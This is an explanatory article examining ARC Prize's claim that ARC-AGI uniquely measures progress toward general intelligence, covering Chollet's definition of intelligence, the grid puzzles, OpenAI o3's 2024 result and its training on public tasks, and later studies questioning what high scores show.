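# ARC Prize's Claim That ARC-AGI Is the Only Benchmark Measuring Progress Toward General Intelligence

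## What ARC Prize claims and the argument behind it

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which systems are scored and compared. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The series is now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop. On its main page about the series, *ARC-AGI Series*, the Foundation claims that "ARC-AGI is the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence." The sentence was still there in November 2026.

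The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the popular definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work.

The claim goes back to June 2024, when Knoop and Chollet launched ARC Prize as a competition, with more than $1 million for open-source systems that could beat the benchmark. ARC Prize (2025) announced the Foundation the following January. Its founders wrote that nearly everyone in tech had heard of ARC-AGI by then. By 2026, according to ARC Prize's own history, all four frontier labs were including ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model.

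### How the wording has changed

Knoop's launch post on the forum Hacker News, in June 2024, called ARC-AGI "(to our knowledge) the only eval which measures AGI" ("eval" means benchmark). ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024), dated 5 July, dropped "to our knowledge" but claimed only to measure progress, calling ARC-AGI "the only benchmark that measures our progress towards AGI". By September, ARC Prize's home page had the boldest version, "the only formal benchmark of AGI", which a reader could easily take to mean that a system with a high enough score is an AGI.

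Two later versions of the claim are narrower. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March of that year, it wrote that ARC-AGI-1 had been the only benchmark to pinpoint the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond pure memorization, which is a claim about one historical event. It also called ARC-AGI the only benchmark to choose tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard. That is a claim about design, and could be true even if the scores meant very little. On an alternative home page, online by March 2026, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI "the only benchmark that measures fluid intelligence", psychologists' term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as opposed to using stored knowledge. This version claims less about what the test measures, but still implies that no other benchmark measures it.

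In November 2026, ARC Prize took a position between these. It claimed that the benchmark measures progress toward general intelligence as a whole, but not that it tests for AGI.

### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) provides the argument behind all these claims. It argues that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, such as chess, Go or Dota 2. High skill is a sign of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some more general ability to learn it. A machine can reach the same skill without that ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor what its makers had learned was much use for anything except similar board games.

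Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by adding training data. His example of the second is a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each, and responds to a new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table can "solve" any video game, but it gets no better at handling anything different, because its rule for judging similarity stays the same. OpenAI's Dota 2 system trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

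Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks.

The scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system, with each task weighted by how much we value it. For human-like intelligence, these are the tasks of human life. On this view, intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and general intelligence is a matter of degree.

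The other three terms are measured against the length of the shortest computer program that would do the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system in effect contains before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant, new information the system takes in while learning. It is counted only until the system has learned the task, so a system that needs ten lessons of a hundred-lesson course is counted as having had ten. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest solution that works perfectly in training. If that solution also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and passing the test shows no intelligence.

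Put together, the formula has this structure:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. Their totals are 0.5 and 1.0, so the first is twice as intelligent on that task. The full version also averages over the possible courses of training and counts only those in which the system reaches the required skill, so unreliable learners score lower.

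Nobody calculates this number for a real system. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, and Chollet listed the failure to quantify generalization as one of his benchmark's weaknesses. An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score is just the share of tasks that a system solves, so the tasks have to be designed to make that share reflect what the formula defines.

### The puzzles

Each task in these two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 pairs on average in the original set. In each pair some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented task, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells:

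```
           Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input      R R .          G . .          Y Y .
           R . .          . . B          . . .
           . . B          . B B          P P P

Output     R R .          B . .            ?
           R . .          . . B
           . . R          . B B
```

In both examples, the smaller shape takes the colour of the larger one. In the test, this rule turns the yellow pair pink, although neither colour appears in the examples. The answer is P P . in the top row, an empty middle row and P P P at the bottom. "Blue becomes red" fits Example 1, where the blue cell turns red, but not Example 2, where the blue shape stays blue and a green cell changes. "A single cell takes the colour of the other shape" fits both examples but can't be applied to the test, which has no single cell.

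*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, applies Chollet's terms to this kind of task by treating the example pairs as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. The gap between the rule about single cells and the rule about size is a small example of generalization difficulty.

Grids in real tasks can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver must build the whole output grid, including its dimensions, and one wrong cell fails the task. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, but the limit was later reduced to two.

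The invented task requires very little knowledge, since one only has to see touching cells as an object and compare sizes. Chollet meant every ARC task to be like this and to draw only on "core knowledge", the basic notions that, in a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, humans have at birth or acquire very early. These notions cover objects and how they touch and persist, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. They exclude language and learned symbols such as arrows, because a test in English, for example, would favour any person or machine that had already studied English.

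The test sets are hidden so that developers can't prepare a system for the specific tasks. Chollet wanted tasks that were new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise solve the puzzles themselves and program in the answers. The 2019 corpus had 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, whose providers may see the tasks as they pass through their servers. It uses the private set, which no outside party has seen, to score the prize competition.

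ARC Prize chooses tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI." It argues that humans are the only proven case of general intelligence, so whatever they do easily and machines cannot do shows what machines lack. Chollet's first evidence that the tasks were easy for humans was thin, because it was only that at least one of three high-IQ people had solved each task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and admitted to the evaluation sets only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The human panel's average score was 60%, so "easy" is a slightly generous description.

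### The argument in three premises

The case for the claim comes down to this:

1. General intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency.
2. ARC-AGI scores track skill-acquisition efficiency.
3. No other benchmark does.

Chollet presented his definition of intelligence as a useful one, not the "one true" definition, and the best defence of it is practical. A company might automate accounting, then radiology, then freight dispatch, using a large set of training data for each. It would be making steady progress by the economic definition of AGI, yet its systems might still be unable to do a job for which no data exist. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could take up any of these jobs, and others that nobody has thought of yet. ARC Prize says it wants AGI so that machines can invent and discover, and for that goal learning efficiency looks like the right thing to measure.

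The link from efficiency to scores follows from the formula. If every test-taker gets the same few examples, and the tasks need only knowledge they all share, then priors and experience hardly differ between them. The denominator is then roughly constant, so whoever solves more tasks is the more efficient learner. This works only if the priors are comparable. Chollet wrote that such a test should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, which is a problem for language models trained on much of the internet. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet established the test's validity, meaning that nobody had shown how well ARC scores predict performance at anything else.

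Chollet objected that most tasks in rival benchmarks are known in advance, so developers can train for them. He made this complaint even about suites of many different tasks, such as the Atari games or the language benchmark GLUE. ARC Prize adds that other benchmarks test specialized or superhuman skills, which it calls "PhD++", and so reward stored knowledge. But ARC Prize added the word "only" itself. In his 2019 paper, Chollet called ARC "merely one attempt" at such a benchmark and sketched alternatives.

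### Measuring progress and certifying AGI

This argument can hold even if a system with a perfect score is not an AGI. The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) wrote that beating ARC-AGI was "necessary, but not sufficient" for real-world AGI, and that any AGI would beat it. If so, a low score would rule out AGI. According to the forum summary *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), Chollet likewise said in a 2025 talk that the benchmarks measure incremental progress and that a high score does not show that a system is an AGI. The Foundation wrote in March 2025 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. By that criterion, no score on a single version of the benchmark would be enough to establish AGI, and the evidence would be a failure to build the next version. So far the Foundation has kept finding such tasks, most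 recently the interactive games that ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced in March 2026.

A test measures progress toward AGI only if rising scores mean that systems are getting closer to it. Passing a test can be necessary for AGI without the test meeting this condition. Any AGI could do long division, for example, but the pocket calculator brought nobody closer to AGI. The weaker claim therefore needs the second premise as much as the stronger one did.

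### The flat years, 2020 to early 2024

The argument got much of its force from the benchmark's first few years, when nobody scored high on it. The winner of the first public competition, held in 2020 on the data-science platform Kaggle, solved 20% of the hidden tasks. By early 2024 the best score was 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). Even that rise may overstate the progress. Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) notes that the two best entries of 2020, combined, already scored 31%. Language models improved enormously over the same years. According to Sequoia Capital's write-up of an interview with Knoop, many other benchmarks quickly reached human level while ARC "barely budged". Mitchell put language models, without much special prompting, at around 10% on the training tasks, which are the easier ones.

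If ARC-AGI had been measuring the same thing as the other benchmarks, its scores should have risen with theirs. They didn't, so it was measuring something that more data and larger models had not improved. ARC Prize went further and concluded that progress towards AGI had stalled.

That further step is weaker, partly because of who was competing. Entries had to run without internet access, which kept out the large commercial models, and before 2024 they had five hours on a single modest graphics processor. The entry that set the 2023 record used all five hours. Mitchell also describes only a small, devoted following before the prize money arrived. Scores then rose quickly. In September 2024 ARC Prize's home page still had the headline "AGI progress has stalled", above a leaderboard on which the top team had 48%. The competition closed that year with a best score of 53%, and in December OpenAI's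 o3, running outside the competition's computing limits, scored well above that.

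## What OpenAI's o3 scored in December 2024 and how the score was used

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI ended twelve days of product announcements with a livestream about o3, a model it had not yet released. o3 followed o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. After going through results in coding, maths and science, the presenters brought on ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with more computing power.

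### The test

Chollet wrote up the result the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had tested the model on 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings, one with 6 samples per task and one with 1,024. The larger setting took about 172 times as much computing power and raised the semi-private score by 12 points.

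| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public score | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Text generated per semi-private task | 335,000 tokens (word fragments) | 57 million tokens |
| Cost per task, estimate of December 2024 | about $17 | about $3,000 |
| Cost per task, estimate of March 2025 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| Cost per task, estimate of December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

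The cost estimates vary so much because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. The first figure for the smaller setting was $6,677 for the 400 public tasks (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, and its estimates rose about tenfold (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*). In December 2025 it switched to the prices of o3-pro, which reversed most of the increase. The 75.7% result took first place on the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 cost limit, but at the March 2025 prices the semi-private tasks alone would have cost $20,000. ARC Prize estimated that a person would charge about $5 per puzzle, less than any of these estimates for o3.

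Kamradt told viewers that human performance was around 85%, which made the higher score "a major milestone". But in results ARC Prize published the following March, the average member of its human panel scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, while 98% of the tasks had been solved by at least two people each. o3's best score on those tasks, 91.5%, was therefore far above the average participant's and somewhat below the 98% that people had solved collectively.

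Earlier language models had done much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (September 2024), GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set and o1-preview, the early version of o1, scored 18%. ARC Prize gave those two models only one attempt at each task, which accounts for part of the gap with o3.

### Training on the puzzles

ARC Prize's post also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much it had helped.

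OpenAI's presenters had been vaguer on the livestream. In Coconote's automatic transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, one presenter calls ARC-AGI a benchmark "that we've been targeting". Another then seems to say that OpenAI did no specific work on it, but the software garbled the passage.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this misled people. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he wrote that an ordinary listener might have supposed o3 took the test as a person would, with only a few examples to go on. He quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that models close to AGI would no longer need training on the specific task. According to Marcus, Chollet agreed publicly that OpenAI should ideally have also shown results for a version without such training.

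The objection is especially strong against ARC-AGI because Chollet's definition of intelligence divides skill by priors and experience, and three hundred practice puzzles count as experience. If a person without that practice gets the same score as o3, the person is the more efficient learner, but the score alone does not show this.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected the replies in *o3, Oh My*. Rythm Garg of OpenAI said that the ARC puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that OpenAI had not tuned the final model further for them, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained o3. Mowshowitz added that the previous record-holders had trained on far more puzzles, many of them synthetic, and that o3 needed only a very plain prompt asking it to find the common rule. The training set is also meant to be used, and ARC Prize compares it to learning the symbols of arithmetic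 before solving equations.

These replies answer the charge in the title of a LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, because o3 followed the rules. But Marcus's main complaint remains unanswered, since OpenAI and ARC Prize never published the score that would have distinguished general ability from practice.

Apart from any effect of practice, some of o3's gain may have come from reading the puzzles better, with no improvement in working out the rules. Mike Bober-Irizar, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that language models do much worse on larger grids, although size makes no difference to people. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 80% fewer of them. If this explanation is right, o3 was the first model that could reliably keep track of a large grid written out as text.

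### What people made of the score

Some people concluded that AGI had arrived. Mowshowitz records that Yana Welinder called o3 AGI because of its ARC result, then later changed that to "partial AGI". Evan Mays, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also called it AGI but later deleted the post. Adam D'Angelo, who sat on OpenAI's board, found it "wild" that the results were public and the market still wasn't pricing in AGI.

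Others used the score to argue that AI progress had not slowed. In the month before the announcement, people in the field had debated whether larger models and more data still brought the expected gains. Goldman wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024) that o3 showed the limits had not been reached. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), called o3 a step change as influential as the release of GPT-4. The conclusion that progress had not slowed was much safer and did not depend on ARC-AGI, because o3 had improved on nearly everything OpenAI showed.

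Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that people were "overindexing" on the ARC result and that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating the benchmark would not imply AGI. Marcus (2024), in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025*, made the same point. He added that OpenAI had shown o3 working only on maths, coding and IQ-style puzzles, and that outsiders had not yet been able to try it on anything open-ended.

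The benchmark's name probably encouraged people to read the score as a sign of general intelligence. It was called ARC until the 2024 competition, when the organizers added "AGI", purportedly to distinguish it from unrelated benchmarks, according to Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. Brenden Lake, a New York University professor whom Marcus cites, said the test should never have had that name.

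Chollet wrote in the report on the test, "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI," and he did not think o3 was AGI. Even at the larger setting, it had failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that were very easy for people. He expected its score to fall below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was still in preparation.

He was also much more impressed than Marcus. He called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, and wrote that it fixed language models' basic inability to recombine what they know when they meet a new problem. He also wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", which went further than the evidence allowed, since he conceded later in the same post that one could only speculate about how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning and used a second model to judge them. Nat McAleese of OpenAI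 described it more simply, as o1's method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) scaled up further, which sounds more like an extension of an existing method than a new architecture.

### The "exact moment"

Before o3, ARC Prize had cited the benchmark's low scores as evidence that progress towards AGI had stalled. In March 2025 it claimed that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show "the exact moment", late in 2024, when AI got past memorization. The two claims are at least consistent, because if a flat score shows a stall, a sudden rise should show that the stall has ended.

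ARC Prize's own account of 2024 is harder to fit with the second one. In December, before the o3 result, ARC Prize (2024) announced that AGI progress was "no longer stalled". Besides the gains in its own competition, it cited AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, and o1, which it called the biggest leap in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2. Yet that leap barely showed in ARC-AGI scores. o1-preview scored 18%, only four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, and the two tied at 21% on the public tasks. In September ARC Prize had noted the "massive difference" between o1's results in competition maths and programming and its modest ARC score. It concluded that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, but still could not reason in new ways.

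If the important change came with o1, maths and programming tests showed it three months before ARC-AGI did. If it came with o3, it matters whether other benchmarks jumped too. The figures below come from the livestream, Willison's notes on it and the posts Mowshowitz collected.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 18% | – | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 56.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
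| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 78.3% | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | – | 1,891 | 2,727 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | about 2% | – | 25% |

FrontierMath is the clearest counterexample. The research group Epoch AI had launched it the month before, and the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao had expected AI to be unable to solve its problems for at least several years. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said o3's result came about a year ahead of his median forecast.

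Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, described FrontierMath's problems as new and unpublished. If they were as new to o3 as that implies, it could not have remembered the answers. That would answer a possible objection from ARC Prize that FrontierMath requires expert knowledge, so a gain there might reflect better recall. The ARC-AGI-1 score rose by more percentage points than any other in the table, which makes the benchmark a sensitive test of whatever changed between the two models, though not the only one.

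The word "exact" is doubtful as well, because scores on ARC-AGI-1 had been rising all year. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. The team that scored 55.5% kept its code private, so it could not win. The top entry on the separate leaderboard that allowed commercial models scored 53.6%. One entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write about 2,000 candidate programs per task and checking them against the examples. The same model scored 5% when asked directly.

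Marcus complained that OpenAI's and Chollet's charts both left out such results, making the breakthrough look larger than it was. Within the cost limit, o3 scored a little over 20 points higher than the best existing systems. Chollet also wrote in his post that a large ensemble of cheap competition entries could by then score 81% on the private set.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that this was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days later, reported that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both settings.

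At the high setting, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize declined to rank the result because the tasks it answered tended to be the easier ones. Knoop said the attempt had used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

ARC Prize listed several differences between the two models. The released o3 could process images, while the preview had worked only with text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and did not offer as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI also had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, though some had probably entered its training data indirectly, since they are public.

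Marcus, in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, took the lower scores as a failure to reproduce the December result. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, was equally critical. Strictly speaking, nobody had tried to replicate the December test, because OpenAI never released the model tested. But customers who saw the 87.5% score in December and bought o3 in April did not get the system that scored it.

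People were also quick to use the new scores in arguments about AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen had declared o3 to be AGI on the day of its release, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI’s o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used the new result against him. That is a fair argument if one accepts ARC Prize's view that any AGI would beat its benchmark. Cowen, who had dismissed the subject with "Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah," evidently did not accept that view.

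The retest also comes closest to the missing test of an o3 without direct training on the puzzles. Its 53% score was almost three times o1-preview's, so practice on ARC tasks probably does not explain most of the improvement. The remaining gap to 75.7% could come from the training, the computing power, the product tuning or the different underlying model, and the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

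The o3 result is evidence that ARC-AGI-1 responds to real improvements in AI reasoning, as several other tests do, but it is much weaker evidence that the score tracks learning efficiency. After o3, ARC Prize began publishing a cost per task alongside every score, arguing that intelligence includes how efficiently a system acquires and uses its abilities. But cost per task mostly reflects computing power, and Chollet's formula includes priors and experience instead. The only public information about either for o3 was that it had trained on about 300 puzzles, a tiny fraction of its training data.

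## Whether solving ARC-AGI's grid puzzles shows general intelligence

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. If the scores measure how efficiently models acquire new skills, the best models now learn unfamiliar rules more efficiently than the average member of ARC Prize's human panel, who scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Whether this is true depends on how the models solve the puzzles, and researchers have found several ways to solve them that require little general intelligence.

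### Solving by trial and error

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but argue that ARC-AGI-1 mostly rewards skill. Both were at Lab42, the Swiss institute that hosted ARC competitions in 2022 and 2023.

Some critics object that every puzzle's rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as recolouring or mirroring. Programmers have already written such sets in code. The solver therefore never has to decide how to represent the problem, which is often the harder part. Someone planning a long journey, for example, has to see it as a trade-off between money and time before comparing any routes.

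A solver can also check a rule before answering, because the correct rule must reproduce every example exactly. A program can try "blue becomes red", reject it when it fails on the second example, and test thousands of other rules using only computing time. Most problems in the physical world don't let a solver test guesses this freely. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a robot can practice in a simulation only if somebody already knows enough to build it.

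Melanie Mitchell had a similar worry in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, which describes an early version of Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o system. The system used a prompt about 50 pages long. GPT-4o wrote some 5,000 programs for each puzzle and revised the best 12 into 3,000 more, and the system then chose an answer by a vote among the programs that fitted the examples. It solved about half of a sample of public tasks, but Mitchell was not sure that it used any abstraction. Chess computers likewise search through enormous numbers of moves, while good human players recognize the kind of position they are in and search very little.

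Later systems refined the same approach. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a system from the start-up Poetiq that had a language model write code for each puzzle, ran the code, corrected the errors and combined several runs. According to ARC Prize (2025), this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq conceded that the solver was specialized but said that the system behind it was general.

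Pfister and Jud also said that o3 worked by trying large numbers of possibilities. This is doubtful because it relies on Chollet's guess about how o3 worked, and OpenAI's own description was simpler.

ARC Prize responded with ARC-AGI-2. Many of its rules have several steps, each depending on the previous result, or apply differently in different contexts, which makes blind search much harder. There is also some evidence that models don't always need to search. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000 on it. Ninety-six tokens are too few to try thousands of rules, although a single task is weak evidence.

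These replies don't refute the point about structure, and ARC Prize has more or less conceded it. The same report says that current systems can reliably automate a domain if their training data cover it and answers can be verified. It gives ARC-AGI-2, competition mathematics and programming as examples, and calls such domains "relatively narrow". A high score is therefore evidence of ability at problems with checkable answers. That class is large, but it leaves out much of the range of human tasks that Chollet had in mind.

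### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also draw the right grid for the wrong reason. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, looked for this by asking models to state the rule as well as give the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They sorted the stated rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that don't fit them. They compared these with rules people had written in an earlier study.

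In one puzzle, the solver must pick the middle colour in a line. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer. The model could sort the colours because it receives them as digits from 0 to 9, which Chollet meant to be arbitrary labels.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
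|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

So o3 scored slightly higher than people, but its correct answers rested on an unintended or wrong rule about four times as often.

The human figure is the less reliable of the two. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, and nobody had collected rules for incorrect grids. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they could not solve them by sorting digits. When the models were given pictures too, o3's score fell to 29%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so the score understated how often it had found the rule.

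A defender of the benchmark can also argue that a machine that finds an odd rule has still learned a rule from a few examples, and that Chollet's definition doesn't require it to think in human concepts. That is fair as long as the rule keeps working, which two studies from 2026 tested.

*PotARCin* gave five models further tests on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the usual way, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the range was 1% to 8%.

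Anyone's score would fall if one mistake in five tests counted as failure, and the study has no human scores to show by how much. Its follow-up on GPT-5.4 is more informative. The researchers took 20 tasks on which the model had passed every test and ran ten more rounds of each with fresh examples. The model failed at least one round on 15 of the tasks but passed 70% of rounds on average, which suggests that it had usually learned the rule but could not apply it reliably.

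*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness with the ordinary format. It tested eight open-weight reasoning models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the one or two in the original ARC tasks. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. The usual scoring method would count many of those partial successes as solved. But frontier models may be more consistent than those tested, as a later Qwen model of the same size scored only 42% on ARC-AGI-2.

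The study also found evidence in the models' favour. Puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or removing objects, produced similar patterns of internal activity in Qwen even when the puzzles looked quite different. The pattern for one puzzle was closer to the pattern for another with the same operation than to the pattern for one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for visual similarity barely changed this result. Qwen seems to form some general idea of "move" or "remove", though the researchers have not shown that it uses this idea to find its answers.

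### Tiny networks with good scores

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with billions in large language models. It drafts an answer and improves it over up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time, starting from random values. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

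Such systems soon became very cheap to train. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes a 28-million-parameter network that reached 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1 after $2 of training. It reports a cost 333 times lower than the Tiny Recursive Model's, which implies that the latter cost about $670. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an improved version that trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card and also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

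These networks can only solve grid puzzles, yet the Tiny Recursive Model scores higher than GPT-4o (5%) and o1-preview (18%). The comparison is rough because the small networks were tested on the public tasks and the language models on the semi-private ones, but the gap is large. GPT-4o is the more general system by any ordinary standard, so a higher score does not mean greater generality.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of the Tiny Recursive Model to find where its performance came from. It scored 40% on the 400 public evaluation tasks by voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. With a single attempt at the original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. The model already scored 38.25% after its first recursive round, so the later rounds added little.

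The model learns an identification code for each puzzle. When the researchers replaced this code with a blank or random one, the score dropped to zero, even though the grids were the same. They suggest that the code selects a stored solution, which the rest of the network carries out. The model therefore can't solve a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples and learned a code for it.

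ARC Prize, by contrast, gave the Tiny Recursive Model first place in its 2025 paper awards and CompressARC third, and called the generalization of such a small network "remarkable". This praise makes sense under Chollet's formula, because a network that starts from random values and sees three examples has very few priors and little experience. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, also treats the success of small systems as support for Chollet's view of intelligence.

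But the designers supplied some of the missing priors. The Tiny Recursive Model trained on a thousand variants of each example, made by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. This training in effect taught the network that a rule should still hold after such changes, which is useful knowledge about ARC puzzles. Chollet had warned in 2019 about raising a system's skill by supplying priors in this way.

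Mondorf and colleagues also found that a small network may need a lot of experience. They trained the 18-million-parameter network VARC on three examples of each of their puzzles, and it solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4%, more than any language model in the study. They left out the usual tricks, such as altered copies of the puzzles, so VARC could probably have done better with three examples. Even so, needing eight times as many examples is a sign of inefficient learning.

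The small networks are the best support for the premise that scores track efficiency, at least among systems that start with similarly little. They are also the clearest evidence that a system can be efficient at grid puzzles without being general.

### Familiarity with the format

In late 2025, ARC Prize was testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and noticed the phrase "Target is Green (3)" in the model's reasoning. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but 3 stands for green in ARC's colour scheme. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training.

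The hidden test sets were meant to prevent memorization, and there is no sign that anyone had memorized the answers. But according to ARC Prize, if the public and private tasks are similar enough, a reasoning model trained on many public tasks can adapt what it learned to the private ones. ARC Prize believed that this was happening on both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and could not say how much it raised scores.

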